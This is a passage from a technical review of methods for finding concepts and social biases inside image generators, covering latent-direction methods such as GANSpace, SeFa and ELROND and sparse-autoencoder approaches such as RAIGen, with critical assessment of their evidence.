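Output audits take their concepts from outside the model. OpenBias proposes attributes from captions, and a comparison of real and generated images through DINOv2 finds only what DINOv2 can represent. Advocates of internal audits think the model is a better source of concepts. A generator that produces varied images must represent how they vary, including perhaps in ways that no auditor has thought to list. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, contrast looking for a model's representation of a smile with browsing whatever concepts it has learned. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, object that methods based on labels or pretrained classifiers find only the directions that researchers already expect.

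Advocates also hope to learn where a skew arises. Counting generated images can show that most of the scientists are men, but not which part of the network causes the skew.

Researchers first developed these ideas on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN's generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into an image in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Moving the latent vector in some direction changes the image, so the task is to find directions whose effects people can name.

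### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, started with single units instead of directions. A unit is one channel of a layer, and its activations form a coarse map of the image. They studied GANs that generate rooms and churches, using a segmentation model to label every pixel in the generated images with one of 336 object classes, as well as some parts and materials. They then compared each unit's most active region with the region of each class, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and it matched tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints.

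A match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also ablated sets of 20 units out of 512. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank. They suggest that the generator had learned no alternative, because chairs are nearly essential to a conference room. If they are right, the most dominant attributes may also be the hardest to remove.

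The best evidence that a fault can be traced to particular units comes from visual glitches. In about ten minutes of looking, Bau and colleagues picked out 20 units that were most active on images with glitches. Ablating them reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units barely changed it (43.17). This result shows only that some faults are concentrated in a few units, and a social bias may be spread more widely through the network.

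The matching is automatic, but the list of classes comes from the human labels used to train the segmentation model. One unit responded consistently to white letterbox bars but received no label because the list had no class for them. In a living-room generator, annotators agreed on a word for 201 of 512 units. The automatic procedure gave confident labels to 154 of these, and 104 of those labels matched the annotators' word.

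### Directions of greatest variation

GANSpace needs no list of classes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The procedure is simplest for StyleGAN, a face and object generator that first converts the random vector $z$ into another vector $w$, which then controls all the later layers:

1. Draw a million random vectors $z_i$, compute the corresponding $w_i$, and find their average $\mu$.
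2. Find the direction of length 1 along which the $w_i$ have the greatest variance:
$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(v^\top (w_i-\mu)\big)^2.$$
3. Find the next direction in the same way, but at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat.
4. Collect the directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, and edit an image by replacing $w$ with $w' = w + Vx$, where $x$ is a list of slider settings.

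This takes about two minutes on a desktop computer. BigGAN, a generator for many kinds of object, has no vector $w$, so Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the activations of an early layer. They then use linear regression to find the change in $z$ that corresponds to each component.

For faces, the largest component mostly changed apparent gender, while the second changed both gender and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotated the head and changed almost nothing else. The computer finds and ranks the directions, and a person moves the sliders, chooses the layers and names the effect.

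The sliders also exposed associations that the generators had learned in training. Making a car sportier moved it to an open road, while making it more of a family car put it in woods or city streets. The male end of a gender slider seemed to place people in front of a microphone. A makeup slider worked on female faces but had little or no effect on male ones. Härkönen and colleagues present GANSpace as a tool for finding biases that would otherwise be hard to identify, and these examples support that claim. However, a slider that runs from men to women shows only that the generator can draw both, and measuring generative bias still requires counting how often it draws each.

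SeFa, short for semantic factorization, finds directions without generating any samples. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the generator's first step, which multiplies the latent vector by a table of weights $A$ and adds an offset $b$. Moving $z$ by a distance $\alpha$ in direction $n$ gives

$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = (Az + b) + \alpha A n.$$

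The change, $\alpha An$, is the same for every image. If $An$ is zero, the move has no effect, so Shen and Zhou look for the directions of length 1 that make $\lVert An\rVert^2$ as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero under this constraint gives

$$A^\top A\, n = \lambda n.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, which are the directions that this matrix scales without turning. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals $\lVert An\rVert^2$, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues come first. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on sampled vectors. With SeFa, too, a person has to name the directions.

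### Why the largest variations may not be concepts

Both methods rank directions by how much they change the numbers inside the generator, which need not match what people notice or can name. Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the 50 leading directions in the later layers of a street-scene generator. Apparently 36 of them caused an obvious change and only 15 had a clear meaning. (The paper's caption gives the two counts the other way round, but then more directions would be meaningful than visible.)

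A nameable concept can also involve too small a change to rank highly. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in a face generator because, according to Shen and Zhou, glasses are not a large variation. The directions they list for glasses and gender have identical scores. Each changes a classifier's gender score by 0.55, its age score by 0.46 and its glasses score by only 0.09.

Rarity makes this worse for methods that use samples. Suppose an attribute shifts the activations by a distance $L$ whenever it is present, and that it is present in a share $p$ of the samples. The variance along its direction is then

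$$p(1-p)L^2.$$

This variance is $0.25L^2$ for an attribute in half the samples, but about $0.01L^2$ for one in 1% of them. The rare attribute would have to shift the activations five times as far to rank equally. An attribute in 99% of samples has the same variance as one in 1%, so directions with more extreme skews rank lower. If every sample shows a man, gender contributes no variance. A search for the largest variations within one prompt's outputs may therefore miss the worst biases.

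The components can also mix attributes, because PCA forces them to be at right angles and the model's concept directions may not be. For example, let the direction for age be $a = (1, 0)$ and the direction for glasses be $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, with strengths that vary independently, each with variance 1. PCA returns $a + b$ as the first component, with variance 1.6, and $a - b$ as the second, with variance 0.4. Moving along the first makes a face older and adds glasses, while moving along the second makes it older and removes them, so neither component changes age alone.

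Correlations in the training data have a similar effect even when the concepts' directions are at right angles. Older people wear glasses more often, so PCA captures age and glasses varying together. Labels help only partly. A direction that an earlier method fitted to labelled images of glasses changed the glasses score by 0.24 and the gender score by 0.37.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled, meaning that one edit changes several attributes. Replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, separated the attributes better. But statistical independence does not guarantee that a direction captures a single concept. Härkönen and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's principal components were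 already nearly independent, although some mixed gender with rotation.

### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko replaced the criterion of large variation with one of distinctness. They train a set of $K$ directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. In each training step, the generator makes one image from a random latent vector and another after a shift of size $\varepsilon$ along direction $k$. The reconstructor sees both images and guesses the direction and the size of the shift. Training minimizes the average of

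$$L_{\text{cl}}(k,\hat k) + 0.25\, L_{\text{r}}(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon),$$

where $\hat k$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ are the guesses and the two terms measure their errors. The directions change along with the reconstructor, so they drift towards effects that are easy to distinguish. They need not be at right angles, which is why *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose this method. A person sets $K$ and names the results.

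One direction in BigGAN removed the background from a picture, an effect few people would have thought to look for. To test the method more broadly, Voynov and Babenko asked eleven assessors whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily interpreted property. The table gives the share of positive ratings.

| Generator's training images | Learned directions | Random directions | Coordinate axes |
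|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 47% | 6% | 0% |
| Anime faces | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity faces | 30% | 29% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 19% | 66% |

The learned directions were hardly better than random ones on celebrity faces, the case closest to social bias. On anime faces, the reconstructor identified the direction 99% of the time but only 26% of the ratings were positive, so a network can reliably distinguish changes that people cannot describe.

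Li and Xu, in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, used a generator's latent space to search for bias directly, although in a classifier and not in the generator itself. They wanted to find an attribute that sways the classifier without anyone having to guess it. Their method moves a latent vector along a candidate direction in $N$ steps, generates an image at each step, and records the probability $P_i$ that the classifier assigns to its target, such as "male". It then adjusts the direction to minimize

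$$L_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lvert P_{i+1} - P_i\rvert,$$

which falls as the predictions change more. The easiest solution would be to turn men into women, so a penalty keeps the direction close to right angles with the target's own direction. Users can exclude biases they already know about in the same way. The search itself needs no labels for the unknown attribute, but fitting the directions to avoid does require labels, and a person has to interpret the final series of images.

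Li and Xu's method found that a cat classifier depended on the shade of the fur, a tower classifier on whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and a bedroom classifier on the number of beds. When they excluded age, glasses, pose and smiling, it found that lighting and baldness affected gender classifiers.

The method's accuracy was modest. The cosine similarity between the direction it found and a reference direction for the biased attribute averaged 0.17 on one face collection and 0.06 on another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random directions in 512 dimensions average about 0.035, so the second result is not far above chance. The competing method scored lower on both collections, with 0.05 and 0.02.

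### Directions in diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single latent vector that determines the image, since it works in many steps and takes a prompt as well as noise. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues found a substitute. They showed that the activations at the U-net's bottleneck, its coarsest layer, have a semantic structure (recounted in *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026). In Stable Diffusion, the bottleneck has 1,280 numbers at each of 8 × 8 positions, and adding the same vector there at every step can change one property of the image.

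Researchers can learn such a vector from the model's own images. To get one for "female", they generate images of "a female person", add noise to them, and ask the model to remove the noise with the prompt "a person". The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only a vector $c$ that is added at the bottleneck, so as to minimize the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y, c)\rVert^2,$$

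where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction, $x_t$ the noisy image at step $t$ and $y$ the shortened prompt. Since the prompt no longer mentions gender, the vector has to supply it. People who use this approach call the directions self-discovered, because no one labels any images. A person still chooses the concept, so the method can help to correct a known bias but cannot reveal an unknown one. The vector can also absorb other regularities in its training images. Vectors learned from celebrity photographs, for instance, affect the composition as well, because most of the faces are centred.

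Conceptor, a method from 2023, expresses a model's associations with a prompt as words. It represents a concept as a weighted mixture of words from the text encoder's vocabulary and trains the weights so that the mixture reproduces the images the model generates for that concept. A person picks the concept and reads the words with the largest weights, which can show biases as well as ordinary visual associations. For example, if "woman" ranked high for "nurse", that would suggest a gender default to check by counting images.

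SliderSpace (Gandikota et al., 2025) applies PCA to diffusion models. It generates many images for one prompt and converts them into vectors with CLIP, a separate network that places images and texts in a common space. The principal components of these vectors become the sliders. A person supplies the prompt and interprets each slider. Skierś and colleagues object that CLIP may represent the images differently from the generator, so SliderSpace can miss variations that CLIP captures poorly.

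To support the objection, they moved in a straight line between two prompts, such as "person" and "old person", and traced the resulting images in CLIP's space. The distance between the endpoints was 17% of the length of the path. Much of the extra length may come from small fluctuations between images rather than a strong curve, because successive steps had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and purely random jitter around a fixed point would give about −0.5.

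ELROND gets its directions from the diffusion model itself. It generates 10,000 images for a prompt such as "a picture of a dog" and repeatedly picks two of them, $i$ and $j$. It adds noise to image $i$, lets the model estimate the clean image, and computes

$$g_{ij} = \nabla_e \big\lVert f_t(e, z_t^{(i)}) - z_0^{(j)} \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $e$ is the vector for the word "dog", $z_t^{(i)}$ is the noisy version of image $i$, $f_t$ is the model's estimate of the clean image, and $z_0^{(j)}$ is image $j$. The gradient $g_{ij}$ gives the change to the word's vector that moves the estimate towards image $j$. ELROND collects 10,000 such gradients and breaks them into directions with PCA or an SAE.

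Skierś and colleagues tested this on a small diffusion model that draws squares, triangles and circles, which vary in three, four and six attributes respectively. The method recovered 94% to 97% of the space these attributes span. For circles it estimated eight dimensions instead of six, but the two extra directions changed the image six to nine times as much as random ones. The model had apparently learned to respond to them even though they matched no attribute in its training data. In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, ELROND's directions also changed images far more than random directions of the same length.

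In the main comparison, steering with ELROND's directions produced more varied images than SliderSpace did. With equal computing time, ELROND's images were more varied for four of five concepts. But for all five, the more varied set of images matched the prompt slightly less well, so the difference in variety may partly reflect how strongly each method steers the model.

ELROND automates every step before naming, but it leaves many directions and features to name. PCA gave 65 to 95 directions per concept, and the SAEs gave 1,425 to 1,880 active features. Some had no visible effect or produced only chaotic textures. Skierś and colleagues wanted to help users explore a model and did not measure social bias.

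### Principal components of sampled text

*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) applies the same idea to language models and also automates the naming. The only human input is a single prompt, which the model answers 30 times at a setting that makes less likely words more common. For each answer, the program averages the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens, and PCA finds the two main directions among the 30 averages. The program then steers the model both ways along each direction, and another language model, Llama 3 8B, compares the resulting texts and names the difference in one word, such as "formality".

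To check the results, Mallavarapu and Gu asked people which stylistic sliders they would want for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched a request. The test was fairly lenient, because a direction had to resemble only one request and synonyms counted. But PCA on vectors from a separate text encoder, instead of the model's activations, reached only 38.4% and mostly found differences such as length. This is direct evidence that a model's activations can reveal distinctions that are harder to find in its outputs.

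The advantage depends on the model. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, only 35.3% of the directions matched, because the largest variations were in formatting. The method has been tried only on style, and its small sample would limit its use for finding bias. If a model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, a set of 30 samples will contain no such answer about three times out of four.

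## Finding concepts inside image generators with sparse autoencoders

Methods that rank directions by variance put rare attributes near the bottom of the list. Researchers can avoid this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because they can rank its features by any criterion. RAIGen, which looks for rare attributes, ranks features partly by how seldom they are active. Before ranking features, researchers must choose which activations to train the SAE on. Image generators complicate this choice because they compute new activations for the whole picture at every denoising step.

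### Layers, positions and denoising steps

The U-net in SDXL Turbo contains 11 transformer blocks that relate positions in the image to each other and to the prompt. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and kept the four that affected the picture most. For each one, they recorded the update (output minus input), which isolates the block's contribution. Other methods, including Sreelatha and colleagues' RAIGen, use activations from the bottleneck, where earlier researchers had found meaningful directions. *CASL* (2026) also uses the bottleneck, and links SAE features to concepts chosen in advance.

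The SAE trains on the activation vector at each grid position as a separate example, without the position's coordinates. RAIGen generates 5,000 images per prompt in 50 steps, and the bottleneck has 8 × 8 positions, so a single prompt yields 5,000 × 50 × 64 = 16 million examples. Working position by position also shows where in the image a feature is active, since the grid of its activation strengths can be enlarged to the size of the image to give a heatmap. The SAE can still pick up properties of the whole scene because the network has already mixed information between positions.

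SAEs capture only part of a model's activations. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 20 active features per position, the SAEs explained 45% to 65% of the variance in the activations computed from the prompt. A concept that lies entirely in the unexplained part cannot appear among the features.

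Researchers handle the denoising steps in several ways. SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, so Surkov and colleagues trained only on one-step images. Their features still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo took four steps and when the ordinary SDXL model took 20. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step they studied. This fits each SAE to its step, but features from different steps can't be compared directly, so the researchers matched features with similar labels. RAIGen pools the activations from all steps into one SAE.

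An SAE can also receive the current step as an input. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator built from transformers instead of a U-net. Its sparse networks are transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Without this input, the transcoders for the text part of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. The dictionary explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 51% for separate SAEs of the kind Surkov and colleagues used. However, the two percentages describe different activations because the separate SAEs processed one-step images.

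Steering has a further complication. At each step, most diffusion models make one noise prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and another with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$. They then exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_c + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Tinaz and colleagues set $\omega$ to 7.5. If strengthening a feature shifts both predictions by $\delta$, their difference stays the same and the result moves by only $\delta$. If it shifts only the prediction with the prompt, the result moves by $8.5\,\delta$. This would explain why Surkov and colleagues saw no tiger stripes in SDXL when they added a "tiger texture" feature to both predictions. The stripes appeared when they added it only to the prediction with the prompt, and the method worked best when they also subtracted it from the prediction without the prompt.

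### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo contribute

Surkov and colleagues found that the four blocks have different roles. In the half of the U-net that shrinks the image, down.2.1 mostly affects composition, including the size and arrangement of objects. In the half that enlarges the image again, up.0.0 adds local details, while up.0.1 adds colour, texture and lighting. The role of mid.0, at the bottleneck, is less clear. Its features respond to recognisable things, such as people in the background, but changing them has little visible effect.

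One test prompt was for a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Turning off one feature in down.2.1 removed the string of lights behind the sloth, and turning off another changed the type of suit. The active features in up.0.1 related to shadows, fur texture and the glow of the lights.

To check whether features are more coherent than neurons, they compared the images on which each feature was most active. These images had an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.76 in CLIP's embedding space, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for single neurons, 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images generated from the same prompt. Features are therefore more specific than neurons, but still far from perfectly specific.

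A second test transferred features between pictures. The model generated images of a pig and a bunny from the same noise, with otherwise identical prompts. The researchers then added the pig's most characteristic features and subtracted some of the bunny's while the model generated the bunny. For the same amount of visible change, transferring SAE features brought the picture closer to the target description than transferring neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture.

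For changes of colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from up.0.1, while for the other edits most came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, although it had strong effects in the other experiments, perhaps because the paired pictures already had similar compositions. These differences between blocks suggest that using an SAE on a single block for bias detection will tend to reveal some kinds of skew and miss others. For example, an SAE trained on up.0.1 would probably reveal a skew in lighting more readily than a skew in the number of people.

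### When layout and style become fixed

SDXL Turbo's features came from a single step, so they could not show how a picture develops. Tinaz and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They labelled each feature with the objects it tended to be active on, and used the labels to predict where the objects named in a prompt would appear.

At the first step, when the model's estimate of the final image still shows nothing recognisable, the predicted and actual regions already overlapped. Their shared area averaged about 26% of the total area they covered together. These early predictions were rough, since two equally large regions with that score would have about 41% of their area in common. By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as accurate as at the end.

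Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features to test whether they cause the layout, which prediction alone cannot show. They strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere, then checked whether the object appeared there. For style, they strengthened features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes across the whole picture. They counted a style edit as successful if CLIP rated the new picture as closer to the target style than the original.

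| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity to the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

The object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance. The early layout edits used ten times the strength of the middle ones, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the middle edits already distorted the picture, and making them stronger would probably not have moved the object. The style measure is lenient, because even a tiny gain in similarity counts as success. By eye, the final edits changed only minor textures, and the early ones rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style.

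Lei and Yao found a related pattern in SDXL. As denoising proceeds, the features for a concept become less active in the early downsampling block and more active in the middle and later blocks. Someone who finds a concept at one block and step may therefore need to intervene at another to change it. RAIGen ranks features at the last step, when the picture is clearest, but the results of Tinaz and colleagues suggest that edits have the least effect then.

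### How RAIGen finds rare attributes

Sreelatha and colleagues generated 500 images each of doctors and managers with SDXL to show why rare attributes need to be searched for separately. White people made up 95.6% of the doctors and 87.0% of the managers. When the researchers told the model to avoid drawing white people, the share of Black people rose sharply, but the share of East Asian people rose only modestly. So suppressing a dominant attribute does not restore all the others, and someone who wants to restore them has to know what they are.

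RAIGen uses a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE with a large dictionary often splits a concept into pieces. When Sreelatha and colleagues tried one, it learned one feature for the right eye and another for the left, and both looked like rare attributes. A Matryoshka SAE contains a smaller dictionary within the full one. In RAIGen, the first 2,048 of the 20,480 features form the coarse level, and training minimizes

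$$\mathcal L = \alpha_1\lVert h - \hat h^{(1)}\rVert^2 + \alpha_2\lVert h - \hat h^{(2)}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat h^{(1)}$ is the reconstruction from the coarse features alone, $\hat h^{(2)}$ is the reconstruction from the whole dictionary, and the $\alpha$s are weights. Because the coarse features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, they tend to capture broad concepts, while the other features add detail. RAIGen ranks only the coarse features.

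For the ranking, the model generates 5,000 images from the prompt, and the SAE processes the activations at the last step. RAIGen computes two numbers for each feature. The activation frequency $\nu_i$ is the share of images in which feature $i$ is active at any position. The distinctiveness $d_i$ measures how unusual those images are. To compute it, RAIGen converts every image $x$ into a CLIP vector and averages the vectors, weighting each by the feature's strength $s_i(x)$ on that image:

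$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_x s_i(x)\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x)}{\sum_x s_i(x)}.$$

The distinctiveness is the cosine distance between $\mu_i$ and the plain average over all images. RAIGen rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$\text{score}_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i).$$

Three invented features for "a photo of a doctor" show how this works.

| Feature | Frequency $\nu$ | Distinctiveness $d$ | Score |
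|---|---|---|---|
| Female doctor (rare and distinct) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Hospital corridor (common and distinct) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| No common theme (rare but meaningless) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ranking by rarity alone would put the meaningless feature first, while ranking by distinctiveness alone would put the corridor almost level with the female doctor. The meaningless feature scores low on distinctiveness because its images have nothing in common, so their average is close to the average of all images. This safeguard needs enough images, because the average for a feature active in only three could be distinctive by accident.

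Distinctiveness itself also favours rare features. Suppose a feature is equally strong in every image where it is active. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ be the average of those images, $\mu_{\text{out}}$ the average of the others and $\mu$ the average of all. Then

$$\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu = (1-\nu)(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}).$$

The score multiplies the difference between the two groups by 0.9 for a feature that appears in 10% of the images, but by only 0.1 for a feature that appears in 90%, so rarity affects the score twice.

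RAIGen next removes near-duplicates, keeps features with scores in the top tenth and passes them to GPT-5.2 to name. In SDXL's images of doctors, it found female doctors, doctors in framed portraits and doctors with a medical chart in the background. For "a photo of an assistant", it found cats and dogs, which appeared in 15% of the images and which few people would have thought to check for.

Sreelatha and colleagues also pooled the attributes that SAEs found for doctors in three versions of Stable Diffusion, then counted them in 1,000 images from each version. The SAEs were used only to find the attributes, and the counting was an ordinary audit of the models' outputs. Women and Black people were rare among the doctors in version 1.4 and less rare in 2.1. SDXL drew beards too often and almost never produced the outdoor settings and vintage clothes that sometimes appeared in version 1.4's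 images.

Reversing RAIGen's ranking does not produce a list of dominant attributes, because the lowest-scoring features were mostly fragments or had no clear meaning. Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that the SAE spreads common attributes over many features, whereas a rare attribute can fit into one.

### How strong the evidence for RAIGen is

RAIGen assumes that a rarely active feature represents a rare property. Sreelatha and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew how often each property occurred. They trained a Matryoshka SAE and matched each feature to the property it tracked most closely. Across 20 runs, the features' frequencies and those of their matched properties had an average rank correlation of about 0.99, where 1 means the same order.

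The test supports the assumption for cases where features match properties almost one to one, but many features in SDXL do not match this closely. The table compares three rankings for "a photo of a doctor". Attribute presence is the average share of images that contain the named attributes.

| Ranking | Features with no nameable attribute | Attribute presence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 62.5% | 0.08 |
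| Distinctiveness only | 10% | 0.26 |
| Combined score | 20% | 0.15 |

Scoring by frequency alone finds the rarest attributes but also many features without a clear meaning, so the combined score is a reasonable compromise. The low presence when scoring by distinctiveness alone is consistent with the calculation above.

In the main experiment, the attributes RAIGen found for ten professions had a presence of 0.205 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.194 in SDXL. For 50 captions of everyday scenes, the figures were 0.220 and 0.199. The attributes found by OpenBias, an output audit that ranks attributes by how uneven they are, had a presence of 0.941 for the professions and 0.933 for the scenes. The paper gives the same OpenBias figures for both models, which would be unlikely if they had been measured separately. Two vision-language models judged whether each attribute was present. The paper combines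 their answers by majority vote but doesn't explain how it breaks ties.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.94 is weak evidence about which method is better. RAIGen selects features for rarity, which partly explains their low presence, while OpenBias looks for what most images share, so its high presence shows that it works as intended. The comparison does confirm that features that rarely activate also rarely appear in the finished images, which was not guaranteed.

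A preliminary experiment shows more clearly why low presence is a poor measure of quality. Sreelatha and colleagues adapted OpenBias so that a language model proposed rare attributes, such as Hispanic teachers and non-binary cashiers. The average presence of these attributes was 0.021 for the professions and 0.058 for the scenes, far below RAIGen's. They conclude that the generator fails to encode these concepts, but an average above zero means that at least some of them appeared in the images, unless the judges were wrong. Prompting the generator for each attribute directly would better test whether it can draw them.

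The RAIGen paper also compares RAIGen with a simpler method that needs no activations. The simpler method groups the generated images by their CLIP vectors and treats the ten smallest of 50 groups as candidates. Across six professions, the attributes it found had an average presence of 0.44, against 0.18 for RAIGen. (The paper gives 0.37 for the simpler method, but its six individual results average 0.44.) This comparison is fairer because both methods look for rare attributes and use the same naming procedure. The small groups often mixed several attributes, so the name could describe something common. The result is evidence that SAE features separate attributes better than this way of grouping images, but other output audits might do better.

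People also found the attributes rare. In one study, 25 participants each looked at ten random images of a profession from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many showed each of six attributes found by RAIGen. The averages ranged from 0.70 images for chief executives to 2.64 for sheriffs, so the low presence was not merely an error of the automatic judges. The study did not test whether RAIGen missed other rare attributes, or whether the names describe what the features respond to.

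Sreelatha and colleagues then changed the output by having a language model add each discovered attribute to the prompt, for instance turning "a photo of a doctor" into "a photo of a female doctor". The deviation from equal shares fell from 0.50 to 0.22 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.49 to 0.23 in SDXL. The images matched the original prompts slightly less well.

Part of this improvement follows from the design, because each image in the "revised" set has an equal chance of coming from the original or the revised prompt. If women appear in 15% of images from the original prompt and in all images from the revised one, the set contains 57.5% women, and the Fairness Discrepancy falls from 0.49 to 0.11. The mixing produces this near-even split without the generator having learned anything about balance. The experiment does show that the generator can draw the attributes when prompted. But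 the correction uses only words, which would work equally well if a person had thought of them, so it is not evidence that changing the features themselves would help.

Other checks were more encouraging. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a similar network, left nine of the top ten features for doctors unchanged. This check used the same SAE, so it does not show whether a newly trained one would find the same attributes. Across nine further prompts, GPT-5.2 could name an attribute for 70% to 100% of the features. The results also depend on settings such as the number of coarse features. RAIGen missed dark skin as an attribute of doctors with 1,280 coarse features but found it with 2,048.

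The number of images matters even more. For doctors, the share of features with a nameable attribute was 10% with 100 images, 50% with 1,000, 80% with 5,000 and 90% with 10,000. With 5,000 images, one prompt takes about 72 minutes on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. Generating the images takes 55 of those minutes, which an output audit with as many images would also need. But RAIGen trains a new SAE for every prompt, so searching many prompts takes a lot of compute.

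RAIGen worked less well on FLUX.1-schnell. The attributes it found for doctors had a presence of 0.11 and included masked doctors and female doctors with curly hair. But more of the high-scoring features lacked a clear meaning, and several had diffuse heatmaps. Sreelatha and colleagues suspect that this is partly because FLUX has no bottleneck like a U-net's. They used only four denoising steps and read only one layer, so other layers might give better results. Newer image generators often use transformers too, so this weakness could limit the method's usefulness.

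RAIGen also cannot find a concept that the generator never learned. If a generator has no representation of a cultural group, RAIGen will find no feature for it. Sreelatha and colleagues therefore recommend combining RAIGen with language models that propose attributes from general knowledge. The SAE can also miss an attribute that the generator did learn, if it merges that attribute with another or leaves it in the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct.

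### Naming and searching the features

RAIGen's findings depend on how well GPT-5.2 names the features. For each feature, GPT-5.2 receives the images where the feature is strongest and heatmaps of the active regions. It must describe what the images have in common without naming anything the prompt already implies, such as a standard tool of the profession. It can also report that it found no attribute.

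The instructions to GPT-5.2 may influence the results in two ways. They include the claim that every feature responds to something specific and consistent, which could encourage the model to find a pattern where there is none. They also use "female doctor" as the example of a good answer for "a photo of a doctor", and RAIGen then reports it as one of the attributes for that prompt. The images do show female doctors, so the finding is probably sound, but an example from another profession would have made a cleaner test.

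GPT-5.2 also has to describe all the consistent attributes at once, which can make an attribute seem rarer than it is. If curly hair and glasses each appear in 30% of images, independently, only 9% show both. A feature that responds to curly hair alone would look much rarer if its strongest images also happened to show glasses.

Surkov and colleagues tested how well such names fit. They gave GPT-4o three sets of images: some on which a feature was inactive, some on which it was increasingly active, and the five on which it was strongest, with copies that masked the inactive regions. Some names were precise, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", and others were vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The procedure produced satisfactory descriptions only for features in the down.2.1 block.

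For down.2.1, the names had an average CLIP similarity of 0.21 to the images that most strongly activated the feature and 0.12 to random images. Images generated from the names scored 0.25, a rough upper limit. The names therefore described the strongest images fairly well, but they were less reliable for predicting whether the feature would be active in a new image. Surkov and colleagues tested this by generating an image from each of the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each name. On average, the feature was active in only 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts.

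Some of the missing 40% may be images in which the generator ignored the prompt. But if a feature named "female doctor" is active for only some female doctors, its frequency will understate how many there are. Counting the attribute in the images is therefore a safer way to measure a skew than using the feature's frequency.

Tinaz and colleagues avoid using language models to name features because these models make mistakes about position, number and appearance, and can invent objects. A heatmap does not always prevent such errors. In the earlier example, ChatGPT described a ring instead of the wooden surface under it. Tinaz and colleagues instead use vision models to tag, locate and outline the objects in 40,000 generated images. A feature receives an object's name if its active region matches the object's outline closely enough. This method can cover far more images per feature than GPT-4o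 could examine. However, it names features after things that can be outlined, so it suits objects such as palm trees better than qualities such as formality. They also found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge of the picture, regardless of what it showed. They suspect that these features are by-products of training and have no meaning.

Recent tools make it easier to inspect features or search for a particular one. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides open software that trains several kinds of SAE on an image generator. The software produces a card for each feature showing its strongest activations, and reports how many features are never active.

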